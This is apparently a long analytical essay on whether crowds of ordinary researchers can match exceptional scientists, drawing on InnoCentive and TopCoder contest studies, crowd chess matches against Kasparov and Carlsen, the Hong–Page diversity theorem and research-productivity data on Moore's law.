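Some problems required only a written proposal, such as a formula for a stable, inactive liquid to use as a placebo injection. The other 58% required experimental results or an actual product, such as a substance that stabilises an enzyme in alkaline conditions. Prizes ranged from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged about $30,000.

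### How many people it took

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 problems from 26 firms. Of up to 80,000 registered solvers, 14,659 opened at least one problem statement, 993 submitted a solution and 59 won a prize. The firms judged 49 of the problems (29.5%) solved.

On average, about 241 people opened each problem and ten submitted a solution. Counting unsolved problems too, there were about 815 openings and 34 submissions for every problem solved. The participants chose the problems themselves, and 65% of those who answered a survey had a doctorate, so they were not a random sample of the public, or even of scientists.

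Solved problems attracted 16.8 submissions on average, compared with 7.0 for unsolved ones. We would expect this if each submission were another chance at a solution, but easier problems may also attract more entries. People were less likely to enter when the prize was large or when the firm wanted experimental results, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suggest that both were signs of a difficult problem.

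In the working paper *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (2007), Lakhani, Jeppesen and two colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of entrants from the effect of their variety. Two of the four worked for InnoCentive. Problems were more likely to be solved if their entrants had a wide range of scientific interests between them. Once the researchers accounted for this range and for the average number of interests per entrant, the number of submissions no longer predicted success. They suggest that variety matters more than numbers. That may be right, but the range of interests tends to grow as more people enter, so this analysis can't cleanly separate the two.

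### Solvers from outside the field

The best-known finding from InnoCentive is that solvers further from a problem's field were more likely to win. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants to rate the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). In his doctoral thesis, *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems* (2006), Lakhani gives average ratings of 3.35 for winners and 2.79 for other entrants. The average winner was therefore slightly closer to the edge of the field than the average loser, but still inside it.

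Comparing only those who entered can be misleading. If outsiders enter only when they are fairly sure of the answer, they will win more often even if being an outsider doesn't help. Jeppesen and Lakhani therefore used two linked equations. The first estimated which of 12,786 people who had opened a problem would submit a solution, taking account of the prize, the type of solution required, the person's interests and how many problems they had opened before. The second estimated which of 320 survey respondents who had submitted solutions would win, adjusting for unmeasured traits that affect both entering and winning.

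With this correction, they report that each step up the seven-point scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, a result significant only at the 10% level. When they left out people who had worked in teams, the evidence for an effect of distance was weaker still (p = 0.11).

Another reason to doubt the size of the effect is that it depends on an implausible baseline. The 3.3% appears to be in percentage points. For someone with the respondents' average characteristics, the published equation gives about a 58% chance of winning if she enters, whether or not she would have chosen to. Only 12% of the respondents won, and it is hard to believe that people who decided against entering would have done nearly five times as well as those who entered. The simpler analysis in the working paper also found an advantage for outsiders, so the direction may be right, but I would not rely on the 3.3% figure.

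The finding also applies only to people who chose the problem themselves. Jeppesen and Lakhani expect that success would fall again among people very far from the field, most of whom probably never entered. *Opportunists in Innovation Contests* (2023) accordingly describes the successful solvers as "(somewhat) removed" from the field. The New York Academy of Sciences' *How an Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* says the most likely winners are "six disciplines removed" from the problem, but the survey did not count disciplines.

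Jeppesen and Lakhani also report that being a woman raised an entrant's probability of winning by 23.4%. They argue that science has kept many women out of its inner circles, so women may approach problems in less conventional ways. They add that women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so those who did may have been surer of their answers. Able women, they suggest, may also have had fewer opportunities in ordinary research jobs, in which case InnoCentive was finding talented people whom laboratories had overlooked.

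This estimate is based on seven women among the 39 winners in the survey and comes from the same equations as the estimate for distance. Among everyone who submitted a solution, 9 of 113 women (8.0%) and 50 of 880 men (5.7%) won, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Finding someone who already knew

One firm found an unexplained abnormality in a drug study, and leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not tell whether it was a sign of toxicity. After the firm posted the problem, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved it within weeks, using methods common in her field. She may have been an ordinary crystallographer, but she did better on this problem than leading toxicologists. Adding many more toxicologists with the same training might have helped less than she did.

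In the working paper's survey of 40 winners, 72.5% said they had based their entry at least partly on an earlier solution, their own or someone else's. The other 27.5% had started from scratch. More than half had made major changes to the earlier solution, so few had just submitted an existing answer. Losing entrants reused earlier work about as often, so having something to adapt was not enough to win.

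Winners also worked longer than other entrants, averaging 74 hours against 36 in the working paper and 112 against 33 in the published study. The extra hours may have helped them win, but people whose idea was already working also had more reason to continue. At about 40 hours per entry, the 34 submissions behind each solved problem took about 1,300 hours, 12 to 18 times the average winner's hours. A firm that could have identified the right person in advance would have avoided nearly all of that work.

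InnoCentive therefore worked by finding the rare person with the right knowledge, not by adding up the efforts of many average people. About nine in ten respondents worked alone, and 71% of the solved problems had a single winner. Firms combined partial solutions from different people in only a few cases. Even when several people won, they had not necessarily worked on parts of one answer. In one case, an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in drug delivery through the skin and an industrial scientist each won a prize for a different solution to the problem of finding a food-grade polymer that could carry another substance.

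Few people won more than once, and Lakhani infers that success depended more on a match between person and problem than on general problem-solving ability. He acknowledges that the sample is too small to rule out a few dominant solvers. With only 49 solved problems spread across many specialities, even an exceptional chemist would have had few chances to win twice. The studies did not measure how winners ranked within their fields, so we can't tell how many were ordinary researchers.

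Lakhani's historical example is the longitude prize. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the proposals, insisted that only astronomy could provide one. John Harrison, a little-known carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. Clocks had been suggested in 1530, but nobody had built one that was good enough. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy, but he was an exceptional clockmaker whose design differed markedly from those of the leading makers. The prize attracted a great many proposals, and its success depended on reaching him. Harrison then needed 40 years and the help of King George III to win recognition, so a broad search can find the right person and still be delayed for decades if the proposals are judged poorly.

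### What the firms contributed

The firms' scientists had already turned a difficulty in their research into a precise question with a clear test for the answer, so InnoCentive's solvers did not have to decide what to work on. Lakhani gives finding a cure for cancer as an example of an unsuitable problem, whereas finding a method to isolate a particular gene might be suitable. Pollok, Lüttgens and Piller (2019), in *Attracting solutions in crowdsourcing contests*, similarly argue that a well-written problem statement reduces uncertainty for potential solvers.

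Writing the problem statement could be a large part of the work. One firm was stuck on its next product. While preparing a problem for InnoCentive, its scientists realised that they needed molecules that could break the chemical links between proteins. They posted that narrower problem, and an outsider answered it with a new approach. The firm's own scientists had found the question, however, and much of an exceptional scientist's value may lie in finding good questions.

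Even with this preparation, 117 of the 166 problems remained unsolved. Solvers succeeded on five of seven problems in biology and 22 of 71 in chemical synthesis, but only one of 16 in analytical chemistry and none of 11 in biochemistry. Some of these groups are very small, so the differences between fields may be due to chance.

It is hard to say whether 29.5% is a good result. It is fairly impressive given that most of the problems had already defeated the firms' own scientists, some of whom had spent years on them, but firms may have chosen problems they thought outsiders could solve. Lakhani could find no published success rate for company laboratories working on similar problems. He proposed giving the same problems to insiders and outsiders and having independent judges compare the results, which would be a much better test.

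### Later evidence

A later study of InnoCentive found no general advantage for outsiders. Acar and van den Ende (2016), in *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity*, analysed 230 entries to contests held between 2009 and 2012, using the same seven-point scale. Distance from the field did not predict winning by itself, but hours worked did. Outsiders did better when they worked hard and concentrated on a few areas of knowledge, while insiders did better when they worked hard and drew on many. Acar and van den Ende had predicted this pattern, but it depends on three factors interacting in a fairly small sample, so the study needs repeating.

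Larger crowds also give firms more solutions to check. Acar, in *Motivations and Solution Appropriateness in Crowdsourcing Challenges for Innovation*, notes that open contests attract many unsuitable solutions, which makes the contests less useful to firms. According to *Distant search, narrow attention* (2015), organisations pay less attention to suggestions from distant sources, and this bias gets worse as the number of suggestions grows. A firm that could read ten entries carefully may, with a thousand, overlook the outsiders it was hoping to find.

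Wazoku, which owns the platform, reports much better results than the early studies did. It puts the success rate at 80% across more than 2,500 challenges (Wazoku, 2025). It also reports that seven challenges in a pilot for NASA drew 221 submissions and that all seven led to an award. These figures come from publicity material, and an award does not always mean that a solution works in practice. For example, one 2026 challenge in Innocentive's *Innovation Builders* series bases its awards on a theoretical evaluation of written proposals.

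Estimates of the financial benefit are also hard to generalise from. Lakhani reports that an independent consultancy valued the solutions to 12 problems from one anonymous firm at $10.3 million, compared with about $394,000 spent on prizes and administration. Forrester's *Total Economic Impact InnoCentive Challenges SCA Case Study* calculated a far smaller return of 74% for another client. The first estimate leaves out the cost of problems that nobody solved, and neither firm is necessarily typical.

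Most of InnoCentive's winners solved their problem alone. Vrolijk (2022), who studied NASA's contests, warns that contests for complex engineered systems work differently, so InnoCentive's results may not carry over to projects that need many kinds of expertise.

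## TopCoder: programming contests and the effect of more entrants

TopCoder, a website where programmers have competed since 2001, gave the same problem to many groups of slightly different sizes and recorded every entrant's skill rating and score. This makes it much closer to an experiment than InnoCentive, whose records cannot show what one more entrant adds to a contest because each problem went to a single crowd.

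### One problem, many groups

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder's regular algorithm contests. Several hundred programmers typically took part at a time, and TopCoder divided them into "rooms" of up to 20. Everyone had 75 minutes to write programs for the same three problems, but they competed only against others in their room, for rank and sometimes for prize money. The website tested each program automatically. A correct program typically earned up to 250, 500 or 1,000 points, depending on the problem, with fewer points the longer the programmer took.

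The study covers 645 problems. It counts each room's attempt at a problem as one contest, for a total of 9,661 contests, or about 15 rooms per problem. Room sizes differed because the number of people rarely divided evenly and because some who had signed up did not appear. Neither reason has much to do with how hard a problem was. TopCoder also rates its members on their past results, much as chess federations do, so the researchers could adjust for the mix of skill in each room.

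That adjustment halved the estimated drop in a room's average score associated with each additional rival, from 9.2 points to 4.6, so the larger rooms probably contained somewhat weaker programmers. TopCoder did not settle on random assignment to rooms until 2004. The evidence that additional rivals lower scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for exactly how much they lower them.

### Less effort but more chances

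A fall of 4.6 points is about 1.6% of the average score. Since everyone had the same 75 minutes, people probably concentrated less when they had less chance of winning, although nobody measured effort directly. Attacks by other entrants probably don't explain the fall. Once time was up, entrants could submit test cases designed to make each other's programs fail, and a larger room contains more attackers, but scores from before this stage fell by almost exactly the same amount.

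The top score in each room hardly changed, because the greater chance of one outstanding program roughly offset everyone's reduced effort, as Terwiesch and Xu had predicted it could. The balance between these effects depended on the problem. TopCoder classifies its problems by 16 fields, such as geometry and graph theory, and about half of the problems belong to only one field. The table shows the change in points for each added rival.

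| Problems | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −4.6 | −0.9 |
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Problems from a single field can usually be solved by a standard method. One problem was to work out how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge of a given length out from the edge of a table. Anyone who knows the right mathematical series can answer it, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A room of 15 contestants was practically certain to produce a correct answer, so a sixteenth could add little and might discourage the others.

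A problem about passing and shooting in basketball combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 produced a correct program. If each person had the same independent chance of success, everyone in a room of 15 would have failed about 11% of the time, and everyone in a room of 20 about 5% of the time, so extra entrants were worth having. Rivals also discouraged people less on problems like this, perhaps because nobody could tell who would win.

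The gain of 2.2 points is uncertain. The published standard errors imply a standard error of roughly 1.9 for this estimate, so the true effect could easily be zero. The evidence that extra entrants do less harm on problems from several fields than on other problems is stronger than the evidence that they do any good. Room sizes also varied little, with 99% of rooms holding between 15 and 20 people. Going from 15 to 20 independent draws from a normal curve raises the expected best by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the study can't show what 2,000 entrants would achieve.

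Copies of an AI model would not try less hard when more copies joined, so only the benefit of extra attempts would apply to them. If lost effort lowers the top score by as much as the average, an extra attempt by itself raises the top score by about 2.6 points on problems from one field and 4.5 on the others. This is a rough estimate, because high scores fell by more than low ones when rivals joined. It also assumes that the copies' attempts would vary as much as different programmers' attempts.

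### Rivals and the strongest programmers

*Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* (Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, 2015) covers 2,775 programmers in 755 of TopCoder's cash-prize contests. Additional rivals lowered the scores of most entrants but raised those of roughly the top 5% by skill rating. With more entrants, a middling programmer has little hope of a prize, while the strongest has to work harder to stay ahead. *Motives, Gender, and Experience*, a 2025 study of 1,677 TopCoder programmers, similarly reports that people try less hard against much stronger opponents.

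A large contest may therefore produce good results partly because it makes exceptional programmers work harder, and that would not show that ordinary programmers can replace them.

### An immunology problem without the biology

TopCoder's weekly problems are exercises that their designers try to solve within the time limit before setting them. In 2013 a group based mainly at Harvard reported a contest on a problem from real research. Immune cells build antibody genes by joining short segments of DNA, and add, delete and change letters along the way. In humans, fewer than a hundred segments can produce around 10³⁰ different molecules. Immunologists who read these genes need to work out which segments each gene came from, for hundreds of thousands of genes at a time.

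Lakhani, Boudreau and colleagues (2013), in *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*, removed all the biology from the question. They told programmers that each of 100,000 strings of letters consisted of one piece from set A, one from set B and one from set C, with errors. They asked for a program that would recover the three pieces. An automatic score combined accuracy with speed. The contest lasted two weeks and offered $6,000 in prizes. Of the 733 people who signed up, 122 submitted a total of 654 programs, and none of the 122 was a computational biologist.

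Thirty of the 122 final programs were more accurate than MegaBLAST, a standard tool from the US National Institutes of Health. The three fastest processed a million sequences in 16 seconds, nearly 1,000 times faster than MegaBLAST. Reviewers found that entrants had combined ten basic techniques in 89 different ways, although a later paper on the same contest reports only 56. Programs that used more of the techniques tended to score higher.

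Comparing the entries with MegaBLAST overstates the result, because MegaBLAST is a general-purpose tool. A fairer benchmark is idAb, a program that one of the researchers, Ramy Arnaout, had written for this task. Sixteen entries beat idAb's accuracy of 77%, and eight reached 80%, close to the maximum the data allowed. The fastest entries were 178 times as fast as idAb, so most of the improvement was in speed. Skilled programmers had greatly improved a biologist's software, which is useful but not very surprising.

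The contest was cheap for its organisers partly because the entrants worked for very little. Lakhani and colleagues report that entrants spent an average of 22 hours each, while the later paper gives averages of 10 and 14 hours for two groups of entrants. The prizes came to between $2 and $5 an hour, depending on which figures are right.

### When entrants could read each other's code

The immunology contest also tested whether entrants should work independently. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2014) describes how the organisers divided the 733 people into three groups with matching skill ratings. In one group, everyone worked alone. In another, everyone could see each program as soon as its author submitted it, and half of the prize money went to people whose code the winners had used. The third group worked alone for a week and then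 shared their programs.

| Group | People who submitted | Programs | Top score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 46 | 319 | 71 |
| Shared in the second week | 43 | 236 | 83 |
| Shared throughout | 33 | 99 | 100 |

The group that shared throughout had the fewest submitters, made less than a third as many attempts as the group that worked alone, and tried fewer approaches, but it produced the best program. Counting draws alone would have given the opposite ranking, because it ignores that people who can build on the best program so far no longer draw from the same distribution.

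Sharing did not help everybody, however. The 90th-percentile score was 94 in the sharing group and 47 among those who worked alone, but the median was slightly lower with sharing (11 against 13). Because there was only one group of each kind, the experiment also can't show whether many ordinary people improved each other's work or one brilliant entrant raised the scores of everyone who copied her. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that sharing could do worse on other problems if everyone settles early on an approach that turns out to be a dead end.

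### How ordinary the entrants were

TopCoder's entrants were ordinary only in that most were not famous. The 2011 study included only entrants from the higher of the website's two divisions, and the average person in the immunology contest had already attempted dozens of TopCoder problems. A typical working programmer might have done much worse.

Lakhani and colleagues do not report how highly rated the immunology winners were. If they were among TopCoder's best, the contest was mainly a way of finding exceptional programmers, much as InnoCentive found people who happened to have the right knowledge. The weekly contests suggest that this is at least partly right. In the 2015 study by Boudreau and colleagues, expected scores rose from around 200 points among low-rated entrants to over 800 among the highest rated. But entrants' ratings and the number and average rating of their rivals together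 explained only about a third of the variation in scores, so lower-rated programmers must sometimes have done very well.

The number of successful entries also suggests that beating the biologists' software didn't require a once-in-a-generation talent. About a quarter of the 122 people who submitted a program beat MegaBLAST on accuracy, and 8 came close to the maximum. At that rate, if people worked independently, about ten submitters would have an even chance of producing at least one program that accurate. The fastest programs were rarer and may have needed someone exceptional.

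In Harvard Medical School's *Unique collaboration shows that hurdles in basic science can be solved* (2013), Arnaout says that no single university could have produced such a result so quickly. This may be true of immunology departments, but the researchers did not test it against the obvious alternative of paying one top-rated programmer to work on the problem for two weeks.

### Three more contests, with uneven gains

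Blasco, Endres and colleagues (2019), in *Advancing computational biology and bioinformatics research through open innovation competitions*, describe three later TopCoder contests with prizes of $8,500 to $20,000. They chose contests that had produced large improvements, so their paper can't show how often contests fail.

The most successful contest asked for a faster way to group antibody sequences by common ancestry. The existing program compared every sequence with every other and needed about 54 hours of processor time for 100,000 sequences. The contest ran for ten days and drew entries from 34 people. The winning program did the job in 1.8 seconds, about 109,000 times faster. Rewriting the old program in a faster language would have made it only ten times faster. The rest of the gain came largely from an insight into the problem by someone outside the field, who noticed that some families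 of antibodies never belong together and others always do, so a program can skip most of the comparisons.

In another contest, entrants had to speed up searches of a database at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre. The median entry was 23 times as fast as the institute's program, but Blasco and colleagues attribute about 70% of that gain to dividing the work among 16 processor cores. Dividing work this way is standard, so one competent engineer could probably have achieved much of the improvement without a contest. The winner also found a cleverer way to store the data in memory.

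The remaining contest asked people to predict the activity of 11,350 genes from measurements of 970 others. Fifty-five of the 88 competitors beat the existing method, by up to 50%. Some of this improvement came from the organisers' training set, which was eight times as large as the usual one. Four of the top five entries used the same basic method, predicting from the most similar known samples. Choosing the best of the five entries for each gene improved the overall result by only 2%, as we would expect if the leading entrants had similar ideas.

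The Broad Institute had hoped that better predictions would help it find links between drugs, genes and diseases. When its researchers tested the winning method on links they already expected, it did no better than the old method. They consider this result inconclusive because the contest had not scored entries on finding links. But the result shows how a large crowd can improve a score without improving the research the score was supposed to help.

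### What made the problems suitable

In all these contests, a computer could score an entry in minutes or less, and each person could write a complete program without waiting for anyone else's. The tasks were also short, lasting 75 minutes to three weeks. Many research problems lack these features. Blasco and colleagues note that even computational biology often has no agreed measure of how good a solution is.

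Designing a good scoring method also takes work. For the immunology contest, the organisers had to create realistic test data and keep some of it secret, because entrants will exploit any accidental pattern that raises their score. They also had to recognise that the immunology problem was really about matching strings of letters, which may have needed more scientific judgement than anything the entrants did.

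A contest among AI copies would need a suitable score as much as one among humans does. If a million copies each wrote a program for the gene-prediction contest, the Broad Institute could easily pick the one that predicted gene activity best, but it would have to test separately whether that program was any better at linking drugs to diseases.

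## Chess champions against the crowd, and the claim that diversity beats ability

TopCoder's organisers needed only one good program, so they could ignore bad entries. A crowd playing a single game of chess has to agree on every move, and one bad move can lose the game after forty good ones, much as one failed step ruins the chemical synthesis described earlier. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is easy to see whether the crowd matched the champion.

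Garry Kasparov played the public over the internet in 1999, and Magnus Carlsen did the same in 2025. Each was the world's highest-rated player at the time. Both played White, and the crowd played whichever move received the most votes.

| | Kasparov, 1999 | Carlsen, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Over 50,000 | Over 143,000 |
| Votes per move | About 5,000 | About 16,000 |
| Time to vote | 18 hours | 24 hours |
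| Official advice | Separate recommendations from four coaches | Five coaches commenting in a shared discussion |
| Chess programs | In open use | Against the website's rules |
| Result | Kasparov won in 62 moves | Draw in 32 moves |

TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the 2025 crowd cast 508,000 votes, so the average participant voted on only three or four moves.

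### Who found the moves in 1999

Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report that 90–95% of voters saw only the moves the coaches recommended. The others met on a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular, respected analysts. Several strong grandmasters also helped, including Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was in progress.

The most influential coach was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old who was already the US women's champion. The crowd played her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th, even twice when the other three coaches all preferred something else. On move 10 it played a queen move that nobody had tried in a recorded game. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how she found the move on an old pocket chess set, studied it for over a week, showed it to two grandmasters and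 wrote to another coach about it before the vote. The move won with 53% of the vote.

The crowd made its losing move on move 54, when it followed Krush's advice. The other three coaches had recommended moves that would have held the draw. Two of them recommended the same move, which would have won the vote if the voters had divided equally among the four coaches. *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (The Week in Chess, 2025) instead attributes the defeat to voters who ignored the best advice at a key moment. The crowd did reject Krush's choices on moves 51 and 52, and Marko and Haworth thought the second of these votes was probably crucial. But computers have since solved every position with seven pieces, and the game was still a draw after both votes.

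Relying on one excellent analyst therefore helped the crowd for forty moves and then deprived it of the draw. Kasparov was not entirely alone either, since he sometimes consulted two other players and he read the crowd's public discussion during the game. He said he had spent more time analysing this game than any other.

### What changed in 2025

Carlsen's game began from a randomly chosen arrangement of the pieces, so nobody could prepare an opening surprise like Krush's. Chess.com, which hosted the game, predicted in *Announcing: Magnus Carlsen vs. The World Match* that he would almost definitely win, and by a wide margin.

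The crowd nearly gave away a bishop on move five. The move that would have lost it received 35% of the vote and was defeated by 700 votes. In *Magnus Vs. The World Update*, the coach Dane Mattson, writing as Fischwitsch, says this move led early voting until a large team discussion turned people against it. The mistake was easy to explain, because Carlsen could have taken the bishop within two moves. By contrast, the crowd's mistake on move 54 against Kasparov allowed a forced win that could have taken 83 moves, and none of the analysts saw it in time.

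The coaches also argued against one pawn advance for much of the game. It lost by just over 600 votes on move 8 but won the vote on move 12, and Mattson called it a tragic mistake. Carlsen was pleased at first, then realised it was a good move. The crowd was probably lucky, since many voters had wanted to play it earlier just to attack his queen.

The general rules in Chess.com's *How do I play Vote Chess?* forbid chess programs and outside help. The ban would have been hard to enforce, because anyone could run a program stronger than Carlsen at home. At least a third of voters were probably not using one when they chose the losing bishop move, but a few people who did use one could have influenced the discussion.

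A draw was also an easier target than a win, because the crowd only had to avoid serious mistakes, not find a brilliant idea. Carlsen said it had played "very, very sound chess" without choosing the most enterprising moves. Anatoly Karpov easily beat another crowd in 1996, and TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Vs. The World Hits 100,000 Participants, Breaks All-Time Record* that Carlsen beat the Norwegian public in 2014 and Viswanathan Anand beat nearly 70,000 people in 2024. In these five games against reigning or former world champions, the crowds managed one draw and no wins.

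Most of the voters were amateurs, so they don't correspond to ordinary researchers. The coaches come closer, since most were strong professionals well below Carlsen's level. The draw is some evidence that a few such people, helped by a large crowd, can draw with a champion in one slow game. To estimate how many professionals it takes to match a champion, we would need many games between a champion and professional teams of different sizes.

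### What voting can and cannot do

Voting is very good at removing independent errors. Suppose there are two plausible moves, and each voter has a 60% chance of choosing the better one. A majority of 101 independent voters will choose it about 98% of the time. The crowd has a better than 40% chance of getting forty such decisions in a row right, while a single voter would do so about once in 750 million attempts.

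But if each voter has only a 40% chance of choosing the better move, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Voters can easily do worse than chance when a bad move is tempting for an obvious reason, as the bishop move was.

Voting also selects the most common idea, which may not be the best one. If one person in 5,000 sees a winning move, that move is the best of the 5,000 attempts, but it gets only one vote. Somebody has to recognise it and persuade thousands of others. Krush managed this on move 10, but no one did on move 34. Kasparov later said that a quiet bishop retreat on that move would have stopped him from breaking through. The game's moderator had mentioned the retreat, but all four coaches preferred a more active move, which won the vote overwhelmingly.

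### Hong and Page's random groups

If people miss different ideas, a group's variety might matter more than its members' ability. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page famously reported that a team chosen at random from a varied population of capable problem solvers did better than a team of the best individuals.

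Their simulation places 2,000 points around a circle and gives each a random value. An "agent" is a search program with a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It checks the point that lies its first step length ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries the next step length, and cycles through the list until none of the three leads to a higher value. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no agent can improve the result.

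There are 6,840 possible agents (20 × 19 × 18). Hong and Page compared the ten that did best alone with ten chosen at random, and the random ten found higher values on average. The University Record's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says* reports the same pattern for groups of 20 and 40.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation and published an example that makes it fairly clear why the random groups did better. Her ten best agents used only ten different step lengths between them, while her ten random agents used 19. A group stops only at a point higher than every point its step lengths can reach, so the best agents stop at the highest of 11 points and the random agents at the highest of 20. If values are random and spread evenly from 0 to 100, those highest points average about 92 and 95, which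 are rough estimates of the two groups' scores. Ten random agents have about 16 different step lengths between them on average, which gives an estimate of 94, so the random groups' advantage is real but small.

### The theorem and its critics

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which depends on these conditions:

- No agent ever makes a solution worse, and an agent that tries again from its own stopping point gets no further.
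- No agent working alone always finds the best solution.
- Wherever the search has reached, short of the best solution, at least one agent can improve on it.
- One agent is better on average than all the others.

According to the theorem, a large enough random group will then outperform an equally large group of the best agents. Thompson explains the proof using six agents, each assigned to a face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly select all six agents, and together they always find the best solution. If you instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best agents, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the same one, which do no better than a single copy and so sometimes fail to find the best solution.

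Her main criticism is that the conditions already contain the conclusion, because they guarantee that everyone together succeeds and that the best agent alone sometimes doesn't. She also found a counterexample to the published version, which needs an extra condition that no two solutions are equally good. The theorem also doesn't explain the simulation, because every agent gets stuck at the second-highest point on the circle unless the highest is among the next 20 points, which has a probability of about 1%.

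Thompson then tested groups with the maximum possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure. They did worse than the median random group, so she credits randomness instead of diversity. That conclusion is doubtful, because the measure compares agents' lists of step lengths position by position. It treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, though they contain the same step lengths. A group can therefore get the maximum score with only ten different step lengths, no more than Thompson's ten best agents had. Variety in the step lengths themselves probably helps.

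Page's *Making the Difference* argues for diversity on the grounds that different tools achieve more in combination than they do separately. This argument still holds after Thompson's criticism, and the corrected theorem is true, though easy to prove. But neither shows how often real groups meet the conditions.

A more damaging objection is that "ability" means very little in the simulation. Since the values are random, an agent's success on one circle does little to predict its success on the next, so the best agents are mostly lucky. When other researchers used smoother landscapes, where nearby points have similar values and skill can carry over, groups of the best agents won. Diverse groups regained the advantage when there were more search methods to choose from. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) concludes from a replication that diversity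 may sometimes beat ability, but that these models provide no reliable evidence of when.

### An agent from outside the pool

*The Logic of Diversity* describes the result as a varied group of weak agents beating a single very strong one. But in the theorem, the strongest agent comes from the same pool as the others, and a large random group almost certainly includes it. An exceptional scientist may be more like an agent from outside the pool. In the simulation, an agent with all twenty step lengths would do about as well alone as any group could. Thompson points out that an agent that checked every point would always find the highest. No number of ordinary agents could reliably match an agent that checked every point, because nearly every circle has points where they all get stuck.

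The model also assumes that agents immediately know which of two solutions is better. Chess players often don't, and researchers may not know for years. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups might not be preferable on complex problems where it is hard to show that an answer is right. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more than ability when people estimate a quantity, but that ability tends to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Much of an exceptional scientist's work is on such technical or mathematical problems.

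A crowd has an advantage in research that it lacks in chess, because researchers can pursue several approaches at once, while a chess team can play only one move at a time. Someone with an unpopular idea can also test it without winning a vote, as InnoCentive's outsiders did. But neither those outsiders nor the voters in the two chess matches had to find the problem themselves.

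## Fields that multiplied their researchers

The contests and chess matches lasted a few months at most. Some fields of research have grown for decades, and progress per researcher has usually fallen as they grew. There are at least four possible explanations:

- Ideas become harder to find, because researchers make the easier discoveries first.
- Researchers duplicate each other's work.
- Attention is limited, so a larger field overlooks more of its good ideas.
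- A larger workforce reaches further down the range of ability.

If ideas become harder to find, exceptional scientists slow down along with everyone else, so the slowdown is little evidence of how many ordinary researchers it takes to match one of them. Duplication and limited attention reduce how much each additional researcher contributes, however able she is. Only a decline in researchers' ability would be direct evidence that the newcomers are poor substitutes for earlier researchers.

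### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimate that keeping up this pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The pace hardly changed, so progress per researcher fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year.

The economists estimated the number of researchers from spending, not from a headcount. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers and divided it by the average income of American men with a university degree. The result is the number of graduates the money could have hired, although firms spent some of it on machines and materials. The estimated increase ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of each firm's spending the economists attribute to chips.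 For Intel alone, the estimate is 347-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

In this method, a researcher who earns half as much counts half as much. Bloom and colleagues argue that their figure therefore already allows for the hiring of less talented people. This is true only if pay is proportional to output, and Shockley thought the best researchers were paid at most twice as much as average ones while producing around ten times as much. Suppose the whole field in 1971 consisted of ten such people, each earning double the ordinary wage. They would count as 20 researchers but do the work of 100. If the field then hired 340 ordinary researchers, the count would rise 18-fold, to 360, but its capacity would rise only 4.4-fold, to 440. This is an extreme case, because not every chip researcher in 1971 was exceptional, but it shows that falling average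 ability could explain a good part of the 18-fold increase.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper objects to measuring progress in percentages. After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as many transistors as the first. Even if that doubling takes 25 times as many researchers, each researcher adds over a million times as many transistors as one did then. Bloom and colleagues use percentages because economists measure growth that way, and they acknowledge that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

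Research productivity fell in almost every other area the economists studied. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. But research on cotton yields became more productive by one of two measures, and cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s. Relative to the progress made, research productivity fell least for chips. By the economists' estimates, each doubling of chip density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 15%, whereas a doubling of productivity across the economy raises the effort needed to sustain growth about tenfold.

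Chip makers kept up their pace of improvement for four decades by spending more on research, so adding researchers can sustain progress towards a measurable goal. The spending figures don't show how much of the improvement came from ordinary researchers.

### Crowded fields

In most academic fields, an idea makes a difference only if other researchers notice it. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that new ideas are less likely to be noticed as a field grows. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge new work by its relation to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. When many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, and none has time to build a following.

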